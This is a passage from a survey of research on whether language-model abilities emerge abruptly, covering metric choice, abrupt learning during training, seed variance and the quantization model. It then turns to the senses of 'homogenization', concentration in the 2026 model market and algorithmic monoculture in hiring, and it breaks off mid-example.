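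The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't account for how many tasks use each measure. If most tasks use those two measures, most jumps will appear there whatever causes them. The cut-off for the emergence score was also strict. According to Berti and colleagues, a case had to score above 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 85 divided by 10, or 8.5.

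A more direct test used LaMDA, whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the right option. The jumps disappeared, which is good evidence that the threshold mattered on those tasks. But there were only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one had not jumped under the original measure either.

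Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at around a million. With so many curves, a researcher would probably find some jumps even if scores varied only by luck. They also produced jumps on purpose in image models by choosing harsh measures.

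Schaeffer and his co-authors conclude that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities, some of which might genuinely appear abruptly. Their experiments support this conclusion rather than the stronger claim Schaeffer made in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

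### Whether smoother measures settle the matter

One reply, from Wei, is that someone who asks for a sum wants the exact answer. Berti and colleagues show how token edit distance can miss this with the sum of 4237 and 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000. Niroula, in notes on the debate, extends the point to medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, where success also depends nonlinearly on the error per token.

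This is a good reason to keep reporting exact accuracy, but it does not count against the claim about causes. A steady decline in errors over many years may make an accounting program suddenly useful.

Another reply is that jumps also appear under measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already checked three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, using every measure BIG-Bench provided, and the jumps remained. They concluded that exact matching could not be the whole explanation. Berti and colleagues rely on the same results and on a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that counts runs of words shared with a reference translation.

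These results are weaker than they look, because a measure that gives partial credit can still change sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, fell sharply when the error per token rose only slightly. The standard form of BLEU gives zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it requires a matching run of four words. A steady decline in errors could therefore produce a jump in BLEU too.

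Wei and colleagues' loss measurements are better evidence. On the three written-answer tasks, LaMDA's loss fell throughout, so the models were improving before accuracy jumped, but the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the jump occurred. Some later experiments, including those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), found sharp rises in the probability of the correct answer itself.

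On the other side, Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who plotted benchmark results for two much larger collections of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic pattern of a plateau followed by a jump. This suggests that some famous jumps look sudden because few models were plotted. But the collections mix many designs and training methods, and if each model family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still be gradual.

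Drawing a smooth curve through known results is also different from forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues often call the improvement "predictable", but they studied models that had already been trained, and they knew which tasks had jumped. To forecast a jump in accuracy, one would have to project the chance of getting each token right for models beyond those tested, and know how high that chance must be for the task. Loss on general text would not have helped much. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used it to predict how 18 models would rank on hard reasoning tests, and the average correlation with the true ranking was only 0.36.

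Writers in 2026 mostly regard the measurement objection as partly right. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a change in the model and the choice of measure can both help explain why one ability seems to appear suddenly. A model may gradually learn several prerequisites and then combine them in a new mechanism, while the benchmark records only a pass or a fail. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested. Shu and colleagues attribute the apparent sharpness largely to nonlinear scores, but they cite earlier work rather than testing this themselves.

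### Prompting and instruction tuning

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how researchers present the task. GPT-3 began to succeed at three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters when it was given two examples and had to produce the answer directly. In another experiment that Wei and colleagues include, researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. This began to help at 40 million parameters, about one three-hundredth as many, even though the problem was harder. The comparison is loose because the models and training differed, but it shows that a claim about the size at which models can add means little unless it specifies the method.

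Prompting can also widen the gap between small and large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. If researchers use such a prompt at every size, it improves only the large models' scores, so the curve of performance against size becomes steeper.

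Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, complicates the comparison further. A tuned model may succeed where an untuned one of the same size fails, because it recognises the task in the prompt. If only the larger models on a graph are tuned, the effect of tuning will look like an effect of size.

Lu and colleagues tried to separate these influences in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored only slightly above chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mainly tests memory, and Nonsense Words Grammar, which tests grammatical form. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities depend on in-context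 learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

If they are right, many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed separately may have one cause. A family of models gets better at learning from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning, and so improves on every test that supplies examples. The list of emergent abilities would then be shorter, but in-context learning would still be on it, because it is unplanned and much weaker in small models.

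Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion still applies. They point to later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 96.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o3, which answered 87.7% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, the low opinion of language models' reasoning has not held up. But recent systems have also had extensive training after pre-training, much of it aimed at reasoning, so their success is poor evidence about what caused the jumps in GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The study by Lu and colleagues remains relevant to that narrower question.

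### Averaging over easy and hard questions

A benchmark score is an average, and a flat average can hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such changes in the results of 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks where scores are known to jump, including MMLU, arithmetic and a Persian question-answering test.

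They scored each answer with a variant of the Brier score:

score = −(1 − p)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the right option, divided by the total probability it gives to all the options. The best possible score is 0, and giving four options equal probability scores −0.56. Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty, which they defined as the average score of the models below the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. For MMLU, they divided 14,042 questions into ten groups.

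As models scaled up, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. Before the average took off, the two trends roughly cancelled, keeping it flat. The average rose sharply at about the size where performance on the easy questions began its second rise, because both groups were then improving.

Wu and Lo explain the U by arguing that intermediate models learn to answer a simpler question than the one asked. One of the hardest MMLU questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18, which is worse than chance and less than they gave any other option. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't".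 Larger models take the negation into account, and their performance recovers.

Wu and Lo suggest that double descent explains the results on the easy questions. This explanation is more speculative, partly because "easy" means only that small models did well. One question in the easiest group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models gave the first option, 90%, an average probability of 0.44, but they might favour whichever option comes first without knowing anything about the Act. If so, performance on such questions would fall when larger models lost that habit and rise again when they learned the facts.

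These results support the view that an average can make models look stagnant when they are changing a good deal, which is how Berti and colleagues read them. But changing the measure did not remove every jump. Under the continuous score, the curve for the Persian test became smooth, while scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Barez and colleagues therefore cite Wu and Lo as evidence that some transitions are not caused by the measure.

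Wu and Lo also tried to predict the jumps. Using only models below the take-off point, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones. They extended both curves to larger models, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian test, this came closer to the actual rise than the usual method of fitting a single S-shaped curve to accuracy. But they had located each take-off point by eye on the full graph, and they chose the types of curve after seeing the patterns in the data. Someone who had only the smaller models would not have known where to stop fitting or that a jump was coming.

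## Evidence of abrupt learning that does not depend on the metric

The scoring rules that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for jumps do not affect the probability a model gives to a single correct token. If that probability jumps, something other than the scoring rules must have caused it.

Baherwani and four co-authors at New York University tracked it through the training of 50 language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026). The models belong to Pythia, a public family whose developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. They come in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. Runs of the same size differ in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training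 steps apart, and ends at step 143,000.

### Locating the moment of learning

In the first task, the prompt contains a string of tokens that ends in 8 and 9, followed by the same string without the 9. A model has the ability if 9 is its most likely next token. For each run that had the ability at the end of training, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first checkpoint that had it. They tested a checkpoint halfway through, kept the half in which the change must lie, and repeated this until two neighbouring checkpoints remained. This search takes about eight tests instead of 154. They also checked its assumption that a model never loses the ability after gaining it.

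All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between runs of the same size. The probability of the right token stayed very low until the ability emerged, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is 0.7% of the training run, but the model processes about 2 billion tokens in that time, so more frequent checkpoints could show a gradual rise.

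Probability is not a perfectly neutral measure either. If the odds of the right token grew by a constant factor at every step, the probability would follow an S-shaped curve. But the curve would rise gradually, taking about half as long to go from 10% to 90% as it took to go from 1 in 50,000 to 10%. Steady growth in the odds therefore cannot explain a rise that happens between two consecutive checkpoints, unless the ability appears very early in training.

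The same pattern appeared in three other tasks: completing a word that had occurred earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and supplying "Mary" in a sentence in which John gives something to her.

Each task had only one prompt, because different prompts for the same task jumped at different times. A benchmark's average over many such prompts would rise gradually, which seriously limits what the jumps can explain.

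### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

A Transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and combines information from them in those proportions. The weights form the head's attention pattern, and the head's output is

output = S V

where S is the table of weights and V holds the information from each token.

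Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without an ability and the first one with it. They ran a prompt through the later model and recorded one head's attention pattern, S′. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model but made that head compute S′V, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated this for every head, then patched in together the 16 patterns that most changed the probability of the right token. This recovered most of the jump. Patching fewer heads helped less because the heads complement each other. In the repetition task, for example, one head gives most weight to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string.

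This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the intervention produced the ability in a model that lacked it, but it does not show that only the 16 heads changed. The later model's lower layers determined where each head attends, and patching gives the earlier model the result. The heads were also chosen for their effect on the same prompt, which favours a good outcome.

To see whether different prompts use the same heads, they ran the same procedure on several repetition prompts in the largest models. On average, prompts shared about 6 of their top 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in one run to 2 in another. They suggest that a model may learn a method once but learn to apply it to different prompts at different times.

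### A task with a known attention pattern

Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that does. In the linear-map task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on a fixed set of three input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form,

y = A x (mod 2)

where each row of A contains three ones, marking the inputs that matter for one output. The model has to discover these rows from examples.

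The model was a one-layer Transformer with eight heads. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, and each drop came from the model learning one row of A. During one such drop, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant bits. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

When the researchers added a bias towards the correct pattern to every head, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Increasing the number of relevant bits per row from three to eight, out of 16, raises the number of possible patterns from 560 to 12,870. With eight relevant bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bias finished in under 1,000, so the search for the pattern was the bottleneck.

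Partial progress on the task also doesn't improve predictions. If a model knows two of the three relevant bits, its best guess is still right only half the time, because the third bit decides the answer. In much of language, a model that has only roughly learned which words matter can still improve its predictions. The linear map shows how abrupt learning can happen, but not how common it is.

Adding attention heads made the task easier to learn, but adding layers made no difference or made it much harder. MLP-Mixer, which uses a learned mixing of positions instead of attention, learned the task about ten times faster than a Transformer. On a second task, in which each cell of a row depends on its neighbours in the previous row, Transformers did better than MLP-Mixer. The difficulty of learning a pattern therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task and the size of the model.

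### Success and failure at the same size

A skill can appear suddenly during training without appearing suddenly as model size increases. Suppose every run learns a skill suddenly but at a random time, and larger models tend to learn it earlier. If all runs stop at the same step, the share that have learned the skill can rise gradually with model size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this share with far more runs than usual. For one task, they trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. Average accuracy and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly increased gradually,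 with a sharper rise between two and three layers.

The two groups remained when exact accuracy was replaced with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no threshold. The split therefore did not come only from marking nearly correct sums as wrong.

There was also a real threshold, but it came at a smaller model size than one would infer from most single runs. On a similar task, counting from one number to another, one-layer models never succeeded on sequences longer than those in training, however wide the layer. On addition, highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly once models had three layers, or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the skill. Above it, models could succeed, but whether they did still depended on the seed.

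Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes, and that a team trains one model of each size. The chance of seeing failure, failure and success is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405

or about 40%. The other possible results are just as instructive:

| Result, from smallest to largest | Chance | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 40.5% | A threshold at the largest size |
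| Fail, succeed, succeed | 40.5% | A threshold at the middle size |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 10% | Size sometimes hurts |
| All three fail, or all three succeed | 9% | Size makes no difference |

In this example, 81% of teams would see a clean threshold, and they would be evenly split over where it was. Repeating the runs improves the estimate only slowly. With ten seeds at the middle size, the estimated success rate would still have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Baherwani and colleagues' ten runs per size are enough to show that results depend on the seed, but not to plot the success rate precisely.

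Variation between seeds can also make progress appear to reverse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made four-layer models wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded. Wu and Lo proposed a different cause for the U-shaped curve on hard exam questions.

### Evidence from larger language models

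Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the version with 0.5 billion parameters.

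With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was already consistently in the upper group at 10%. Across runs, the losses on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the losses on the training text formed a smooth distribution with a single peak.

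But random guessing among four options gives 25%. The lower group scored below that because its models did not produce a valid option. The split mainly reflects whether a model relearned the answer format, and is weak evidence about how models acquire the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. All the runs also inherited most of their parameters from the same trained model, so the experiment cannot show how much full pre-training runs would vary.

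A grammar experiment shows more clearly what the failing runs had learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main auxiliary. They then tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, and the random seed influenced which rule they learned.

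### Loss as the threshold

It may be better to plot benchmark scores against pre-training loss than against model size, as Du, Zeng and colleagues did in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

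On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. For the two exam sets, the probability of the correct option followed the same pattern. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability, so the early improvement did not mean that models were beginning to find the right answers.

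Du and colleagues propose that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If the score is measured from chance, then

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η the threshold, and f a function that rises as L falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

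where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The model reaches the threshold at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The required size is very sensitive to the threshold. With the exponent of 0.076 in Kaplan and colleagues' law, reducing η − L∞ by 10% quadruples the required size. A smaller model can also reach the threshold by training on more text.

However, this is evidence of a delayed start, not of a sudden jump. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2. That threshold applies only to their training data and their way of dividing text into tokens, so another model's loss can't show whether it has passed the threshold. The experiment with Qwen2.5 also suggests that loss does not fully determine performance, because runs with similar training losses ended up in different groups on MMLU.

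### How sudden steps can make a smooth curve

If models learn skills suddenly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a network learns a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that it either has each one or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that need skill number k is

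p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Let b be the average loss on these predictions before the model learns the skill, and a the loss afterwards. Once it has learned the first n skills, its total loss is about

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^−α

which is a power law in n.

For a small example, take α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0. The first skill is then needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Adding up the shares of the skills not yet learned gives the loss exactly:

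| Skills learned | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.04 |

Learning a skill cuts the loss on that skill's predictions from 1 to 0 in one step. The total loss still follows a fairly smooth curve, and as n grows, each doubling of n comes closer to halving it. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in six Pythia models. At that rate, halving the reducible part of the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills.

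They trained small networks on 500 versions of the odd-or-even task at once, some much more common than others. The networks learned each version abruptly while the average loss fell as a power law, which confirmed that the mechanism can work.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting the tokens that improved gradually depends on several skills. But enough small steps can reproduce almost any smooth curve, so gradual improvement cannot count against the theory. They acknowledge that a continuous process might be a simpler explanation. They also had no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance, as in the example with three model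 sizes.

The theory predicts that the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, the data exponent was larger. The prediction relies on extra assumptions, such as equal-sized skills, so this result counts against the simplest version of the model more than against the idea of separate skills.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those whose losses would respond similarly to changes in the parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues later found that Pythia models learn to continue numbered lists abruptly. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2,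 so the agreement is only rough.

### Looking for steps inside a smooth loss curve

If many sudden changes average out, it should be possible to separate them again. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each training example separately, and they divide the movement of the model's parameters into different directions. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution to the change in loss is approximately

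(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

They first tried the method on a model with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by place value, but did not isolate the skill of carrying. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups also showed a sudden change after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

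The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it makes separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one very pure group. Movement along other directions may also cancel a sudden change along one, in which case the model's predictions need not change suddenly. These hidden breakthroughs are evidence of structure in the learning process, but not necessarily of new abilities.

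Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar groups in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. They labelled the groups partly by hand. The method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of computation, so in its present form it would be hard to apply to a large model.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report another transition that the loss curve does not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

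They argue that several independent measures changed together, which rules out an effect of measurement. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the objection to exact scoring of sums applies here too. Another of their measures divides the text into windows of 21 words, counts the correct words in each and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. Hong and Hong interpret a fall in this ratio below 1 as a sign of hidden order. Yet if each word were correct independently with probability p, the ratio would be

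21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p

It would therefore fall as spelling improved, even if the correct words were scattered at random. For misspelled words the ratio would be p, which rises towards 1. Hong and Hong observed this rise too.

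## What "homogenization" can mean

Most claims of emergence concern one model or one family of models. Claims of homogenization are harder to classify this way, because the word has at least five meanings, and only one of them describes something a single model can have on its own.

| Sense | What it describes | What one would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation of methods | A research field | How much of the field's work uses the same architecture or training recipe |
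| Reuse of base models | A market or a community of developers | How many applications rest on each base model |
| Task versatility | A single model | Its results on many kinds of task |
| Outcome homogenization | A set of deployed systems and the people they judge | How often the systems fail the same people, compared with independent systems |
| Similarity of outputs or representations | A set of texts, or a set of models | How close the texts are, or how alike the models' internal activations are on the same inputs |

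### Methods, models and tasks

The Stanford report uses "homogenization" for both kinds of consolidation. Bommasani and colleagues described a consolidation of methods when they observed that by 2021 researchers were applying similar Transformer models to text, images, speech, tables, proteins and molecules. A biologist who trains a Transformer on protein sequences uses much the same recipe as BERT's developers but none of BERT's parameters, so the protein model could inherit a weakness in the Transformer design but not a bias in BERT's training text. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, a 2025 paper on participation in AI, reads the report as a warning about a standardised recipe.

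Bommasani and Liang use "homogenization" to mean only the reuse of the same few models, but some of their evidence concerns methods. The wide adoption of BERT in language processing is an example of reuse. But they also cite the spread of research on foundation models to music and protein folding, where researchers were training new models.

Liu and colleagues use "homogenization" to mean task versatility in graph models, citing the Stanford report, although that report defines the term differently. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Computer Audition* describes a trend towards "consolidation" in which researchers first settled on a common set of architectures and then moved to a single model for many tasks. But engineering one model to handle many tasks doesn't mean that many companies will build on it.

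### Outcomes and outputs

Outcome homogenization concerns who bears the errors. An applicant wrongly turned down by one lender can try another, but this doesn't help if the other lenders' systems make the same mistake. Stanford University's (2026) summary of a study of hiring software describes "systemic rejection", in which the tools rejected a candidate from several jobs more often than one would expect if each company had assessed the candidate individually.

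Other authors use "homogenization" to mean that texts or answers become more alike. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines it as "making a community more alike" and borrows a measure from ecology. It sorts a model's outputs into kinds, as an ecologist sorts animals into species, and measures the share each kind takes. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) separates similarity among one model's answers from similarity between different models. It also points out that similarity is desirable for some tasks, such as adding numbers, but not for others, such as writing stories.

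Similar outputs do not imply similar internal representations, because two networks can compute the same answer in different ways. Conversely, two small components added to the same frozen base model can use its representations to give different answers.

Some definitions cover several of these senses at once. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), homogenization is the convergence of "AI outputs, processes, or architectures". A count of companies using the same architecture doesn't by itself show that their products behave alike, though under this definition it would seem to.

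### What one model's test scores can show

Suppose a company releases the same model under two names, and ten thousand developers build on one while nobody uses the other. Both get the same score on every test, including tests of versatility, but only the one in use has added to consolidation. Test scores therefore cannot establish consolidation, even once a model has users.

The claim that foundation models "incentivize" homogenization can fairly be read as saying that a model may have a tendency to cause consolidation before any occurs. But that tendency depends on the model's price, licence and rivals. GPT-3's parameters have not changed since 2020, yet few developers would choose it as a base in 2026.

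Scoring each output separately can also miss a loss of diversity across the group. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites an experiment in which help from ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the collection less diverse.

Even the similarity between two models depends on which others they are compared with. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) estimated how much OpenAI's models agreed beyond what the difficulty of the questions would explain. They found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, because the method attributed any question that all of these models missed to difficulty. The estimate rose as they added other developers' models, although the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

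Versatility may encourage consolidation, but either can occur without the other. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, lists a small general-purpose model from Alibaba's Qwen family as having "limited reach" despite its very low price. Consolidation can also occur in a narrow task, such as assessing job applicants. According to Fortune (2026), more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, for this task in May 2023.

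Systems can also fail alike without sharing a model. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), classifiers trained on the same data failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, especially when the datasets were small. Sharing a model doesn't always make results more alike, either. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that the same model could make the structure of students' essays more alike or more diverse, depending on the prompt.

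### The incentive argument

The argument that foundation models lead to consolidation begins with versatility and adds some economics. Its premises are roughly these:

1. One pre-trained model can serve many tasks.
2. Training such a model costs far more than adapting one that already exists.
3. Developers take the cheaper route if it works about as well.
4. Only a few organisations train competitive base models, or most developers prefer the same few.

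If all four premises hold, many applications will depend on a few models. Bommasani and Liang support the premise about cost by noting that most researchers lack the resources to train these models.

The first three premises explain why developers reuse a base model, but not why they all reuse the same few. Let F be the cost of training a base model, n the number of applications that share it, c the cost of adapting it to one application, and s the cost of training a separate model for that application. Reuse is cheaper on average if

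F/n + c < s

Suppose F is $100 million, c is $50,000 and s is $1 million. Reuse is then cheaper once 106 applications share the model. But a market with 10,000 applications could support 94 such base models, which would hardly count as consolidation. The argument therefore needs the fourth premise, and whether that premise holds depends on the market.

### The market in 2026

Two surveys find that a few suppliers receive most of the money companies spend on language models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, in which Menlo has invested, receives 55% of companies' spending on API access to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. An earlier survey by a16z, which The Decoder notes has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of companies' spending on models. The surveys cover different dates and kinds of spending, and each ranks a company its sponsor has invested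 in first.

Whether concentration is rising is less clear. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Menlo Ventures' shares give an index of about 4,100, roughly what two and a half equal suppliers would produce, up from about 2,800 for the previous year's shares (40%, 27% and 21%). But Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, using data that included models offered on OpenRouter. The last figure corresponds to nearly five equal suppliers.

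Developers can also download many models and run them themselves. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. Most of the difference comes from price. A Chinese news report on the same survey, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of usage would come to about 4% of spending. Spending on open models is concentrated, with 61% going to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 15% to DeepSeek.

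The number of available models is a poor guide to how many independent bases there are. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traced which ones developers had made from others. One IBM language model had 146 documented descendants. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies such descendants by a tag that names the parent model, so this kind of count misses descendants whose makers omitted the tag.

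Many companies use more than one AI supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports spending by US businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid any AI supplier. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, about half of those that paid for AI. Paying two suppliers makes a company less dependent on either one, but the company may still use one model for programming and another for customer service, with no replacement ready for either.

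Spending also doesn't reliably show how many applications depend on a model. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A fault in a cheap model that thousands of small companies use could affect more applications than a fault in an expensive one with a few heavy users.

The evidence supports the incentive argument if "a few" means several competing suppliers. High training costs have not left only one supplier, partly because the market is large enough to pay for several. Menlo Ventures puts companies' spending on using AI at $177 billion a year, or $1.70 for every dollar spent on developing models. Developers reuse a few models at any one time, but the leading models change, so these may not be the same few for long. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that developers adopted improved models within weeks and seemed to switch easily. Google's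 share in Menlo Ventures' figures fell from 21% to 9% in a year.

### How a better shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The familiar worry about consolidation is that a fault in a shared model will affect everyone who uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works normally and is more accurate than the alternatives.

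In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or it can buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

Suppose Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 1 and Carl 0. An evaluator who spots Ana's talent ranks them Ana, Ben, Carl, and one who misses it ranks them Ben, Carl, Ana. Human evaluators each spot her talent half the time, independently of one another, while the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time.

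If both firms use people, Ana gets a job unless both evaluators miss her, so her chance is 75%. If both use the algorithm, they either both spot her or both miss her, and her chance is 70%. When the algorithm misses her, the firms hire Ben and Carl. Averaged over the two hiring orders, the expected value of a firm's hire is:

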